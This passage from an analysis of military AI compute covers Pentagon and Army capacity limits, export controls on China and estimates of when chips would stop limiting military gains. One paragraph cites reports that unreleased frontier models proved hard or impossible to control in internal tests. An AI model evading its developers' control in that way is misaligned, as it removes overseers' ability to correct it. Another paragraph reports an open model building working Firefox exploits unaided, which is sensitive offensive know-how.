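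A government could also relax its rules in a war, for instance by moving other customers out of a commercial building, cutting its outside connections and bringing in cleared staff. This would raise u but also increase the risk of spying. Nobody has shown publicly how long such a conversion would take. Amazon now offers contractors a service that it says cuts the time to set up a secret computing environment from months to days, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026). But that service runs on a cloud that is already accredited, whereas a conversion would start with a building that is not.

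### The Pentagon's bottleneck

In May 2026, Stanley told a conference that "compute is a bottleneck" and that his biggest fear had shifted from the adversary to failing to keep up with his own users' demand. He said use of the department's networks had quadrupled during the Iran war. The Pentagon was looking for ways to add capacity at every classification level.

Even by the highest estimate, Maven's language models needed only about 70,000 H100-equivalents at the war's peak, while the United States had millions available for inference. A national shortage therefore doesn't explain the bottleneck. A shortage of accredited capacity, or fear of how fast demand would grow, explains it better. As an official, Stanley also had a budget to defend, and he didn't say how large the shortfall was.

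By September he was saying that "we don't have the capacity" and that the same was true of the whole industry (quoted in Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). He wanted the department to reduce the cost of inference by choosing models of the right size for each task.

Before the May speech, the Pentagon had signed agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks. The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, commits the companies to providing "resources" at IL6 and IL7 but doesn't specify how many chips or when. Having more suppliers makes the armed forces less dependent on any one model, but it adds no usable chips until someone installs the hardware.

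Amazon has published the largest figures. In November 2025 it promised up to $50 billion for nearly 1.3 gigawatts of government computing capacity, and in August 2026 it announced a plan with Nvidia for federal facilities containing 100,000 GPUs, the chips Nvidia makes for AI.

| Plan | Capacity | Classification level | Opening date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with eight companies, May 2026 | None given | IL6 and IL7 | None given |
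| AWS government expansion, November 2025 | Nearly 1.3 gigawatts | Top secret, secret and sensitive unclassified | None given; construction to start in 2026 |
| AWS and Nvidia facilities, August 2026 | 100,000 GPUs | IL6 and above | None given |

If the 100,000 GPUs are as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, they amount to 250,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than three times the least favourable estimate for the Iran war's peak, and between a quarter and a half of what all four kinds of military work would need at full scale. Amazon plans to add 20 times as many Nvidia GPUs, 2 million, across its whole cloud in 2027 and 2028.

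A supply of 1.3 gigawatts would support about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at 1.1 kilowatts each. That figure would be too high for u, because Amazon is dividing the power among three classification levels and between AI and conventional supercomputing. The 100,000 GPUs would need roughly 275 megawatts and may be part of the same expansion, so adding the two plans could count some chips twice.

The capacity of other projects is harder to estimate. In July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave, which rents chips to leading AI developers, announced that it would offer its platform inside SCIF-accredited data centres. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, calls the constraint "not chips but clearance". CoreWeave's partner, the defence contractor Leidos, will handle the accreditation and secure design that a commercial cloud company cannot do alone.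 CoreWeave describes the service as planned, so the chips do not belong in u yet.

The Army is pursuing its own data centres after a call for ideas from industry drew 200 proposals (Myers, 2026, *The Army wants to build a better data center*). A data centre on a military site is not necessarily usable for classified work. If a company builds one on an Army base and sells the capacity to ordinary customers, its chips count towards C but add nothing to u for classified work.

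### Routine use on GenAI.mil

Most military users of AI work on the unclassified side. When the second Trump administration began, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. GenAI.mil had 1.3 million users after five months, 1.5 million by June 2026 (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*), and almost 1.7 million by the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September it still had 1.7 million, out of about 3 million staff, and roughly 500,000 used AI nearly every day.

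This has probably taken very little hardware so far. In its first five months, the platform handled "tens of millions" of prompts. Even 90 million prompts of 5,000 tokens each would average 3 billion tokens a day, which would need about 70 chips, not counting whatever the platform's agents used.

Software limits what people can do with this capacity. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official said GenAI.mil had no interface for other programs to call and no way to build agents or bring the model into an email inbox. But the Pentagon says its staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. The official and the Pentagon may mean different things by "agent", since a saved assistant that answers questions inside the portal is much simpler than an agent that acts in other systems.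 Chips that only serve a chat window should not count in u for work that requires agents to act in other systems.

Extending these models to the secret and top-secret networks, as planned, would increase demand where capacity is scarcest. If the 500,000 frequent users used agents as heavily as SemiAnalysis's staff, they would need up to 12 trillion new tokens a day. That would take about 280,000 H100-equivalents, more than the whole AWS and Nvidia plan would provide.

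### How the Army ran out of tokens

The published numbers suggest that in the summer of 2026 the Army ran out of tokens it had paid for, not chips, although the shortage looks like the bottleneck Stanley described.

In May 2025, the U.S. Army launched a language-model workspace run by the company Ask Sage. Access was free for 30 days, after which organisations had to buy tokens under a five-year contract worth up to $49 million, according to the Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025). The Army's chief information officer told a conference that the workspace gained about 19,000 users in less than 45 days (Breaking Defense, 2025).

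In May 2026 the Army announced unlimited AI tokens. Staff who had signed up but used little reportedly received emails encouraging them to use more. By mid-June the shared pool of tokens had run out, and researchers and engineers at the Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command received a message asking them to cut back. The Army restored limits and renewed the supply at its existing level for the time being, according to TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage*. The supply after 1 October, when the new fiscal year began, was uncertain.

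Accounts of the shortage give two figures that do not fit together. They put the Army's annual pack at 100 million tokens and each user's allowance at 200,000 a month or more, with automatic top-ups. At the basic allowance,

100 million ÷ (200,000 × 12) ≈ 42 users.

A pack of 100 million tokens for 42 people cannot have been the pool for the whole Army. Shared among the 19,000 users of 2025, it would have given each about 5,300 tokens a year, or 4,000 words. It was more likely one standard package, and the Army or its units probably bought many. The size of the full pool is not public, so comparing "the Army's 100 million" with the billions of tokens a day in the Iran war is not very informative.

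The basic allowance for 19,000 users is about 46 billion tokens a year. Three H100s could produce that at the example's rate, though it would take a few hundred under the unfavourable assumptions used for Maven. Giving all 1.7 million GenAI.mil users the same allowance would take only about 260 chips at the example's rate. A cloud company could easily supply that many, so the Army's limit was almost certainly due to money and contracts.

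Money could become a serious limit if people used agents heavily. A single SemiAnalysis employee uses about 240 million tokens in a working day, more than twice the annual pack. At that rate and at $1 per million tokens, 19,000 users would spend the contract's $49 million in 11 working days.

An analyst can usually tell a shortage of money from a shortage of chips by checking whether an agency can get more tokens soon after paying for them. If it can, it was short of money. If the supplier puts it on a waiting list, or responses slow down while its account still has funds, there are too few chips. On classified networks, an agency may have money, and chips may be idle elsewhere in the country, but it still has to wait for an accredited site. Only shortages of chips and accredited sites belong in an estimate of computing capacity.

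### Rationing tokens like fuel

John Mark Suhy, chief technology officer of the contractor Greystones Group, argues in *AI tokens are a consumable. The Pentagon should manage them like one* that buying a bigger pool of tokens would not have solved the Army's problem. The Army bought AI like software, through seats and subscriptions, though every query uses up part of a finite supply. Suhy points out that the armed forces already ration fuel, ammunition, airlift and satellite bandwidth according to the mission. When the tokens ran out, the Army could not tell someone tidying a slide deck from someone supporting a decision about a new weapon, so the limits applied to both.

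Suhy would set limits by type of task, send each request to the cheapest model that can handle it, and track use in near real time. He would also keep a reserve for emergencies and stop rewarding staff and suppliers for volume.

The case for setting priorities is strong, and using cheaper models for routine work would also meet Stanley's wish for models of the right size. The comparison with fuel fails for reserves, because unused chip time can't be stored. If money is the limit, a reserve can be unspent credit. If chips are the limit, it works better as a right to interrupt routine jobs, which use the chips until a crisis begins and then stop within minutes.

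Rationing is also less effective when networks are separate. Ending the use of AI for slide decks on the unclassified network frees no capacity for targeting staff on the top-secret one. In the example state, stopping all routine work would free 10,125 usable chips on the unclassified network, but the top-secret network would still have 2,025. Rationing therefore helps most when each network has its own priorities and its own work that can wait.

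It is also difficult to decide which uses are valuable. The research command that had to cut back was using AI for engineering and coding, which consume far more tokens than writing letters does. A rule that limited the heaviest users would have restricted that command first.

### Reaching troops in the field

Chips in a data centre are useful to a unit in the field only while the link between them works. At about four or five bytes per token, a copy of a model writing 32 tokens a second sends just over one kilobit of text a second, which even a poor radio link can carry. Drone video typically takes thousands of times more bandwidth, so a unit that uses a distant model to analyse its camera feeds is much more exposed to jamming and congestion.

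Old networks add to the risk. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who runs the Pentagon's cyber defence command, said in September that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026) reports his warning that an AI agent might change a network setting and cut communications with soldiers under fire. He would not allow an agent on his network unless its operators understood what it was doing. That caution will slow the spread of agents even where the military has the chips to run them.

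The alternative is to move the chips closer to the troops. Anduril, a defence company, and Amazon are working on mobile data centres for the front line (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril and Amazon’s mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing*). A hypothetical unit with eight Blackwell Ultra chips would count as 20 H100-equivalents and could produce 860 million tokens a day under full load. If it received only a fifteenth of the requests needed to fill its batches, it would produce about 57 million, enough for 7 to 72 worker-equivalents. It would need around 22 kilowatts in a place where generators and their fuel are targets. A mobile unit makes sense for keeping a headquarters working when its links fail, but it is an inefficient way to add to W.

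### Losing data centres in a war

Iran's strikes on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 showed that data centres are targets too. Those were commercial sites, and a large cloud company can often move ordinary customers' work to another region.

Secret work can run in fewer places. Amazon's history of its government cloud lists two secret regions and two top-secret ones. *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (Nextgov, 2025) reported that the second secret region was due to open by the end of 2025. A region usually contains several data centres, so one missile would be unlikely to destroy it, but a power failure or a cyberattack might disable all of it.

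If the example state splits its 3,000 top-secret chips equally between two sites and loses one site, it loses 0.15% of the country's million chips but half of its top-secret capacity, and u for top-secret work falls from 0.04 to 0.02. The hundreds of thousands of chips in ordinary data centres cannot take over that work. Spreading the 3,000 chips equally over ten sites would limit the loss from one strike to a tenth. But the state would then have to accredit, guard and staff ten buildings, and each would have fewer requests to fill its batches.

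## Finding which limit sets the pace

A shortage of usable chips delays a military gain only if everything else the gain depends on is ready sooner. An agency that lacks staff to act on what its AI agents find would get nothing extra from running more agents. To find out which limit sets the pace, an analyst can estimate four dates:

- **Model date:** when a model that can do the job exists.
- **Access date:** when the state may use that model, under its contracts and laws and on the networks where the job is done.
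- **Capacity date:** when W, the work available, is large enough for the job.
- **Use date:** when people, data and weapons can make use of the output.

The gain arrives only when the last of the four conditions is met. The analyst should estimate the date for each condition as if the other three were already met, because otherwise a delay in the model would also push back the estimated date for the chips.

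Compute sets the pace of a gain if the capacity date, when W becomes large enough, comes after all other requirements are met. Even then, the shortage of chips accounts only for the delay after the others are met. If W becomes large enough in month 20 and the last other requirement, the missiles needed to strike the extra targets, is met in month 18, the shortage delays the gain by only two months.

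### The delay formula

Suppose a job needs F times as much work as the state's chips can currently do. If W doubles at a steady pace, then:

**delay = log₂(F) × doubling time of C × s × u × e ÷ k**

Here log₂(F) is the number of doublings it takes to grow by a factor of F. An eightfold shortfall, for example, takes three doublings.

With a military share of 5%, an overall usable fraction of 0.4 and 8 million tokens per worker-day, the example state has

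1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 43 million ÷ 8 million ≈ 108,000 worker-equivalents,

or roughly 100,000. Suppose it wants to search and repair all of its military software, and that this takes 1 million. F is then 10, and log₂(10) is about 3.3. If W doubles every six months, the delay is 3.3 × 6 ≈ 20 months.

| Change | Worker-equivalents available | F | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 10 | 20 months |
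| k ten times higher | 10,000 | 100 | 40 months |
| k ten times lower | 1 million | 1 | None |
| s ten times higher (50%) | 1 million | 1 | None |
| s ten times lower (0.5%) | 10,000 | 100 | 40 months |

A tenfold change in any term moves the capacity date by 20 months. Across the tenfold range for k from METR's software tests, this state's wait therefore varies from zero to 20 months. An analyst who knows W only to within a factor of ten can place the capacity date only to within 20 months either way.

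Although k and s have equal effects in the table, a government can use priority orders to raise s within weeks but cannot do the same for k. For secret work, however, u may fall as s rises.

The formula gives the date when the state can work at the full rate, which matters for a continuous job such as reading each day's messages. A job with a fixed amount of work can start earlier. Suppose the software programme takes 1 million worker-equivalents for one year. With enough chips from the start, the state would finish in 12 months. If it starts with 100,000 worker-equivalents and uses new capacity as it arrives, it finishes in about 23 months, so the shortage delays completion by about 11 months instead of 20.

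Other jobs grow while the state waits. If the amount of code to search doubles every year and W doubles every six months, the gap closes at half the speed, and the 20-month delay becomes 40. If the job grows faster than W, the gap never closes.

### How fast capacity doubles

The doubling time depends on which terms are growing. The world's stock of chips is growing about 2.5-fold a year, and better algorithms improve e ÷ k about threefold a year. Multiplying the two gives growth of 7.5-fold a year, or a doubling about every four months, but only for a military that keeps its share of the chips and adopts new models promptly.

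| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time | Wait for a tenfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 7.5-fold | 4 months | 14 months |
| Chips and algorithms, while s × u halves each year | 3.75-fold | 6 months | 21 months |
| Algorithms only, on a fixed set of chips | 3-fold | 8 months | 25 months |
| Chips only | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 30 months |
| Neither | None | Never doubles | Never ends |

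The six-month doubling in the worked example is therefore a reasonable guess for a military that adds usable chips more slowly than the rest of the country. Capacity on a top-secret network could grow much more slowly, and it will not grow at all if nobody installs new hardware or approves a newer model for that network, however fast the national total rises.

Published figures for hardware alone cover a similar range. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson finds average growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, though that includes 2023, an exceptional year. The growth in agent capacity that Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* implies a doubling every five and a half months. Li's measure is more relevant to agents, but one year of data is a weak basis for a forecast several years ahead.

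### Models that exist but are out of reach

In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace models it was already using because of a contract dispute, not a shortage of chips. Toh and Mullins note that Anthropic's Claude was the first model of its kind on the military's classified networks. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to Vincent, the Pentagon insisted that defence software be available for "all lawful purposes". The negotiations failed in February, and officials expected the move to other models to last until the end of September.

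The armed forces kept using Claude in many systems while they replaced it, so they did not lose seven months of work, but any project that had to wait for the replacement did. With W doubling every six months, capacity grows 2.2-fold in seven months, so the wait delayed such a project as much as having less than half the chips it needed.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that relying on any single company's model had been a mistake. With several approved suppliers, one failed negotiation is less likely to delay access. Michael was pleased with the replacements and said that Maven's users had found Grok "way faster" than Claude or ChatGPT. But he had championed the change, and Toh and Mullins cite reports that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

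Access also limits use of the most capable models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. It also reports that an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some people in and around the companies want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

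OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. It had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

For some jobs, then, a capable enough model already exists but is not yet generally available. A government can get access before the public does. The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos while the company still considered it too dangerous for general release. There is no public record of which agencies, if any, can use the models now being withheld. A state that stole one of these models would not have to wait for permission to use it.

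Withholding a model also gives chips time to accumulate. If a company holds a model back for a year while W doubles every six months, the state can do four times as much work with the model when it gets access as it could have done a year earlier. A job that initially needed up to four times the available compute would no longer be short of it.

### Missiles, records and staff

Better targeting is of limited use to a military short of missiles. CSIS estimates that the US used more than 1,000 Tomahawks in the Iran war (John 2026, *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China*). CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* reports that US forces used about half of their Patriot and THAAD interceptors and PrSM ballistic missiles, and about a third of several other types. New missiles take two to four years to arrive after the Pentagon signs a contract. CSIS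 concludes that the immediate problem is time, not money.

This wait gives computing capacity a long time to catch up. If a gain depends on missiles ordered today, compute sets the pace only if

**F > 2^(time until the other limits clear ÷ doubling time of W).**

If W doubles every six months, it grows 16-fold in two years and 256-fold in four. If it doubles every nine months, it still grows about 6-fold in two years and 40-fold in four. A tenfold shortage of compute for finding targets would probably end before the missiles were delivered.

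It is less clear whether missile supplies were already limiting the war on Iran. At the April ceasefire, CSIS's *Last Rounds?* judged that the United States had enough missiles to continue under any plausible scenario and that the danger lay in future wars. Yet the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) says President Trump reportedly called off a major attack in July because of a shortage of interceptors. Both may be right, since a president can have enough missiles for one war and still refuse to use those that deter China. By 10 November, as Trump considered resuming the war, Park's *Munition Inventories* (2026) found some stocks in good shape and a few critically short.

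The use date also depends on which weapon a target needs. The United States has plenty of JDAM guided bombs, which are as precise as Tomahawks, but aircraft have to fly over enemy territory to drop them. Extra targets are therefore more useful once the enemy's air defences are down.

Poor records are another limit. In November the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no overall plan for munitions, had no office in charge of making one, and did not regularly check its central inventory data against the military services' own records. An AI planner could compare thousands of ways to divide up missiles, but errors in the inventory data would lead to errors in its plans.

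Intelligence and cyber work depends on people, even when it needs no missiles. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that Maven's programme director had left the post and that several other senior jobs in the Pentagon's AI office were unfilled. The Pentagon would not say who ran the programme. Such vacancies can delay decisions about who may use a model and for what, which affects both the access date and the use date.

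These limits depend partly on compute. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whom John interviewed, argues that the lasting remedy is to buy precise weapons cheap enough for commercial factories to make. If AI agents helped design such weapons, more chips could also bring the use date forward, although factories would still have to build them.

### Models are improving faster than chips accumulate

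*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly software work, and the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set.

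A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold each year, compared with 2.5-fold for chips. If the trend held for the 20 months that the example state waits for capacity, the horizon would grow about 47-fold, from 27 hours to nearly 1,300, or more than seven months of full-time work. By the time the state had enough chips for the job it first planned, models would be able to do much larger jobs.

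A longer horizon brings forward the model date for harder jobs, which gives the armed forces more uses for their chips, but it does not raise W, because the same chips still produce the same number of tokens. Suppose the amount of useful military work that AI can do grows tenfold a year, in line with the horizon, while W grows fourfold. The ratio of capacity to need would then fall by a factor of 2.5 each year, and a military that began with ten times the capacity it needed would run short in about two and a half years. The assumption about demand is a guess, but if models keep improving faster than capacity grows, compute will set the pace of more gains than it does now.

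Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that models are much less capable on real work than their benchmark scores suggest. He compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style time horizons extrapolated from those scores. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

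At METR's pace, a 33-fold gap takes 18 months to close, so the model date for a messy real-world job could be at least 18 months later than a benchmark suggests, and later still if real-world horizons also grow more slowly than benchmark ones. The size of the correction depends on the job. Searching code for flaws that a computer can confirm is similar to METR's tasks. Planning a campaign involves unclear goals, missing information and an opponent, so Naam's figures are probably the better guide for it.

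### The arguments for and against compute as the limit

The case that compute sets the pace begins with inference scaling. If a new model's ability depends on long reasoning, k starts high, and so does F. Making k 100 times higher adds 40 months to the wait in the worked example. Ord adds that the first human-level systems may cost more to run than human workers, which would give agencies little reason to use them widely until costs fell. He also notes that the gains from longer reasoning often level off after a few orders of magnitude, so developers are unlikely to raise k without limit. A thousandfold rise would still add five years if nothing else changed.

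Broad automation creates large shortfalls even if k does not rise. Doing all four kinds of military work at full scale would take 440,000 to 1.1 million chips, and the example state has about 20,000 usable ones. F is therefore between 22 and 55, and the delay is 27 to 35 months. That is much longer than the Pentagon took to change models and similar to the wait for new missiles.

In a short war, the doubling time hardly matters. Over the 38 days that US forces reported for their strikes on Iran, W would grow by only about 15% if it doubled every six months. Newly bought chips would also arrive too late, so a government that suddenly needs ten times as much work has to take existing chips from other users.

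Those users are also competing for new capacity. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. If companies outbid the armed forces in peacetime, s falls and W grows more slowly than the national stock.

Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, considers the shortage temporary. He points to a trillion dollars or more of data-centre investment still to come and to rapid gains in inference efficiency. He attributes the crunch in the first half of 2026 to sudden demand from one use, software development. But a similar surge in demand from another use could cause another shortage.

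Falling costs shorten the wait for enough compute. If chips and algorithms both keep improving at their recent pace and the military keeps its share, a twofold shortfall lasts only about four months, less than many approvals take. But a tenfold shortfall still lasts 14 months, so the argument from falling costs is much less convincing for large shortfalls.

Other jobs need so few copies of a model that compute is not a limit. Epoch AI had the open Chinese model GLM 5.3 study Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users and work out how to attack the flaws they repaired. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the model built working attacks on six recent Firefox versions without human help, at about $1,000 each. At $1 per million tokens, $1,000 buys about a billion tokens. If 90% of them are cached, about 100 million are new, which one H100 can produce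 in a little over two days.

The example state's usable chips could run more than 8,000 such attempts a day, far more than there are fixes to study. The pace of this kind of attack therefore depends on when a capable model appears. Because anyone can download this one, the access date arrives almost immediately. The attack must also come before users install the fix. Epoch AI could not repeat the result with Chrome, though it thought that better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

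The remaining argument against compute setting the pace is that other limits last longer. This is convincing for missile strikes, because missile deliveries take years. It is less convincing for reading intercepted messages or searching software for vulnerabilities, where the output can be useful within days if there are enough people to act on it.

### Signs that compute is the limit

Commercial AI services in 2026 show what a chip shortage looks like. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers use up their allowances faster at peak hours and lowered a default thinking setting in its coding tool. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as its coding assistant reached four million developers a week. The podcast SuperDataScience reported that renting H100s without a reservation had become unreliable.

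The tighter limits at peak hours are the best evidence of compute shortages, because a company that only wanted to cut its bills would have less reason to vary its limits by time of day. Sora's closure is weaker evidence, since a company might also close a service because it was losing money.

Each sign of a chip shortage can have another cause:

| Sign | What else can cause it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
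| Jobs wait in a queue | The system is waiting for a security authorisation | See whether the chips on that network are busy |
| Users have a ration of tokens | The budget has run out, as the Army's probably did, or a few heavy users are exploiting a flat fee | Offer to pay for more and see how soon it arrives |
| Users get a smaller model | Officials have not approved the larger one, or the smaller one is good enough | Request the larger model at a quiet hour |
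| Buyers pay a high price for priority | The seller has few competitors | Compare the price with the rent for bare chips |
| A company withholds its best model | The model is unsafe to release | See whether the company uses it heavily in-house and is short of chips for its released models |

Busy chips don't prove that compute is the limit either. A network that does not batch its requests can keep its chips occupied all day while producing few tokens. Poor software can also reduce output. The official who did four hours of government work in 20 minutes at home was 12 times slower at work. If W doubled every six months, it would take about 21 months to grow by that factor, and the growth would not help, because the official lacked software features, not chips.

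A better check is to give one team more inference compute for a few weeks and count the results that people accept and use. If accepted work rises roughly in line with the number of tokens the team uses, compute was the limit. If the team produces more drafts but no more finished work, it probably needs reviewers, better data or a more capable model.

Compute can also be the limit without any of these signs, because people seldom request work they assume is impossible. An agency that has never had the capacity to read every intercepted message has no backlog of requests to do so, and its chips may look sufficient for the work its staff request. In the example state, that job would need about 126 times the usable chips on the top-secret network. Even if capacity there doubled every six months, reaching that level would take 42 months.

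## Comparing rivals with unequal compute

A shortage of chips means something different when there is an opponent. If the example state has to wait 20 months for enough chips to search and repair its military software, it may be safe if its rival has to wait 40, and in trouble if its rival can start at once. When both sides have equally good models and equally productive chips, e and k cancel out:

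**leader's W ÷ rival's W = (leader's C × s × u) ÷ (rival's C × s × u)**

The United States and China come close to this case. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) that American models are only six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, but that the US has about seven times China's computing capacity.

### China's stock of chips

Other estimates of the US lead are slightly higher. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one, and Heim used a factor of ten in 2025. China's chips are hard to count because smugglers brought many of them in and others sit in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Adding the main sources gives about 3 million H100-equivalents.

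| Source | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | about 0.9 million | Sales up to March 2026 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 0.9 to 1.4 million | At least 1.5 gigawatts, at 1.1 to 1.7 kilowatts each |
| Chips rented abroad | about 1 million | Estimate for 2026, before the latest US rule |

The Huawei figure comes from *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which cites Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B. A 910C counts as 0.76 H100-equivalents, and a 910B as at most half that.

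The smuggling figure is from SemiAnalysis. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that by value, China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. Some of these are ordinary servers that passed legally through other countries. But the servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips. The estimate for rented chips is from the South China Morning Post, cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026).

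The total is probably too low, because it leaves out Huawei's sales since March, its Chinese competitors and the Nvidia chips that China imported legally. It still fits the published ratios. If 30 to 40 million H100-equivalents are running worldwide and 72% of them are in the United States, the US total is seven to ten times 3 million.

American policy could change the ratio quickly. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions include a ban on military users and a cap on exports at half the computing power shipped to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The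 cap still allows large sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. They would also roughly double the total in the table.

### Huawei's output and the Horinger site

Without imports, the growth of China's computing power depends mostly on Huawei. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power, because it makes fewer, weaker chips. High-bandwidth memory is the main constraint for now. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese memory factories expand, but over the same period Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.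 Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Cottier and Bye studied satellite images of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and found four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that the site was running, though one building showed no sign of activity. They matched the opening dates to Huawei's sales and estimated that the site held 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed it.

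SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Horinger also uses electricity less efficiently. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts of computing equipment in operation there, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.81 at OpenAI's site in Abilene. China has plenty of electricity, so this inefficiency matters less than the supply of chips.

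Horinger is still large by military standards. At the example's rate of 43 million tokens per chip per day, it could produce 3.5 trillion tokens a day, about 170 times what Maven used on the peak day of the Iran war. Huawei's software may well be less efficient than Nvidia's, but even at a tenth of that rate, Horinger would produce 17 times as many tokens a day as Maven used at its peak.

### The US rule on remote access

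Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use advanced American chips without importing them by renting time in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. US guidance in May had confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence to obtain such chips themselves, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), but renting avoided this requirement. BIS (2026) said a rule in force since 19 November should stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

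Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main provisions:

- Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several that work as a linked whole.
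- Data centres that already provided this much before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for many American companies.

Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, so the threshold is

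12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

750 H100s are a small fraction of the tens of thousands of chips that developers use for training, but they are enough for substantial military inference. At the example's rate, they could produce about 32 billion tokens a day, more than Maven's 20 billion at its peak. The rule can therefore slow the training of Chinese models much more than it can prevent a small, intensive inference job.

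The first reported effects are commercial. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean report that Nanos and colleagues cite, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Its competitor Z.AI (Zhipu) has already missed its date for a new flagship model. One source blamed this partly on American companies' defences against distillation, so the rule is not the only cause, though it could delay the model further. The rule also has gaps. Chinese companies may still legally build data centres inside the United States and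 use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues.

The rule probably takes few chips from the Chinese military directly. Sending secrets to a foreign data centre full of American hardware would be reckless, so rented chips were already nearly unusable for classified work. The indirect effect may be larger. Suppose China has 2 million chips at home and 1 million abroad, and its military uses 100,000 of those at home. Losing the overseas chips would leave civilians with 1.9 million chips instead of 2.9 million, so each further chip the military takes would displace more valuable civilian work than before.

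Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how far US policy could change the ratio between the chips installed in the United States and all those available to Chinese firms, including rented ones. Its ranges for 2030 depend on how well China expands its own chip production.

| US policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies | 7-fold | 3- to 5-fold |
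| Strict enforcement and no more H200 licences | 12-fold | 5- to 17-fold |

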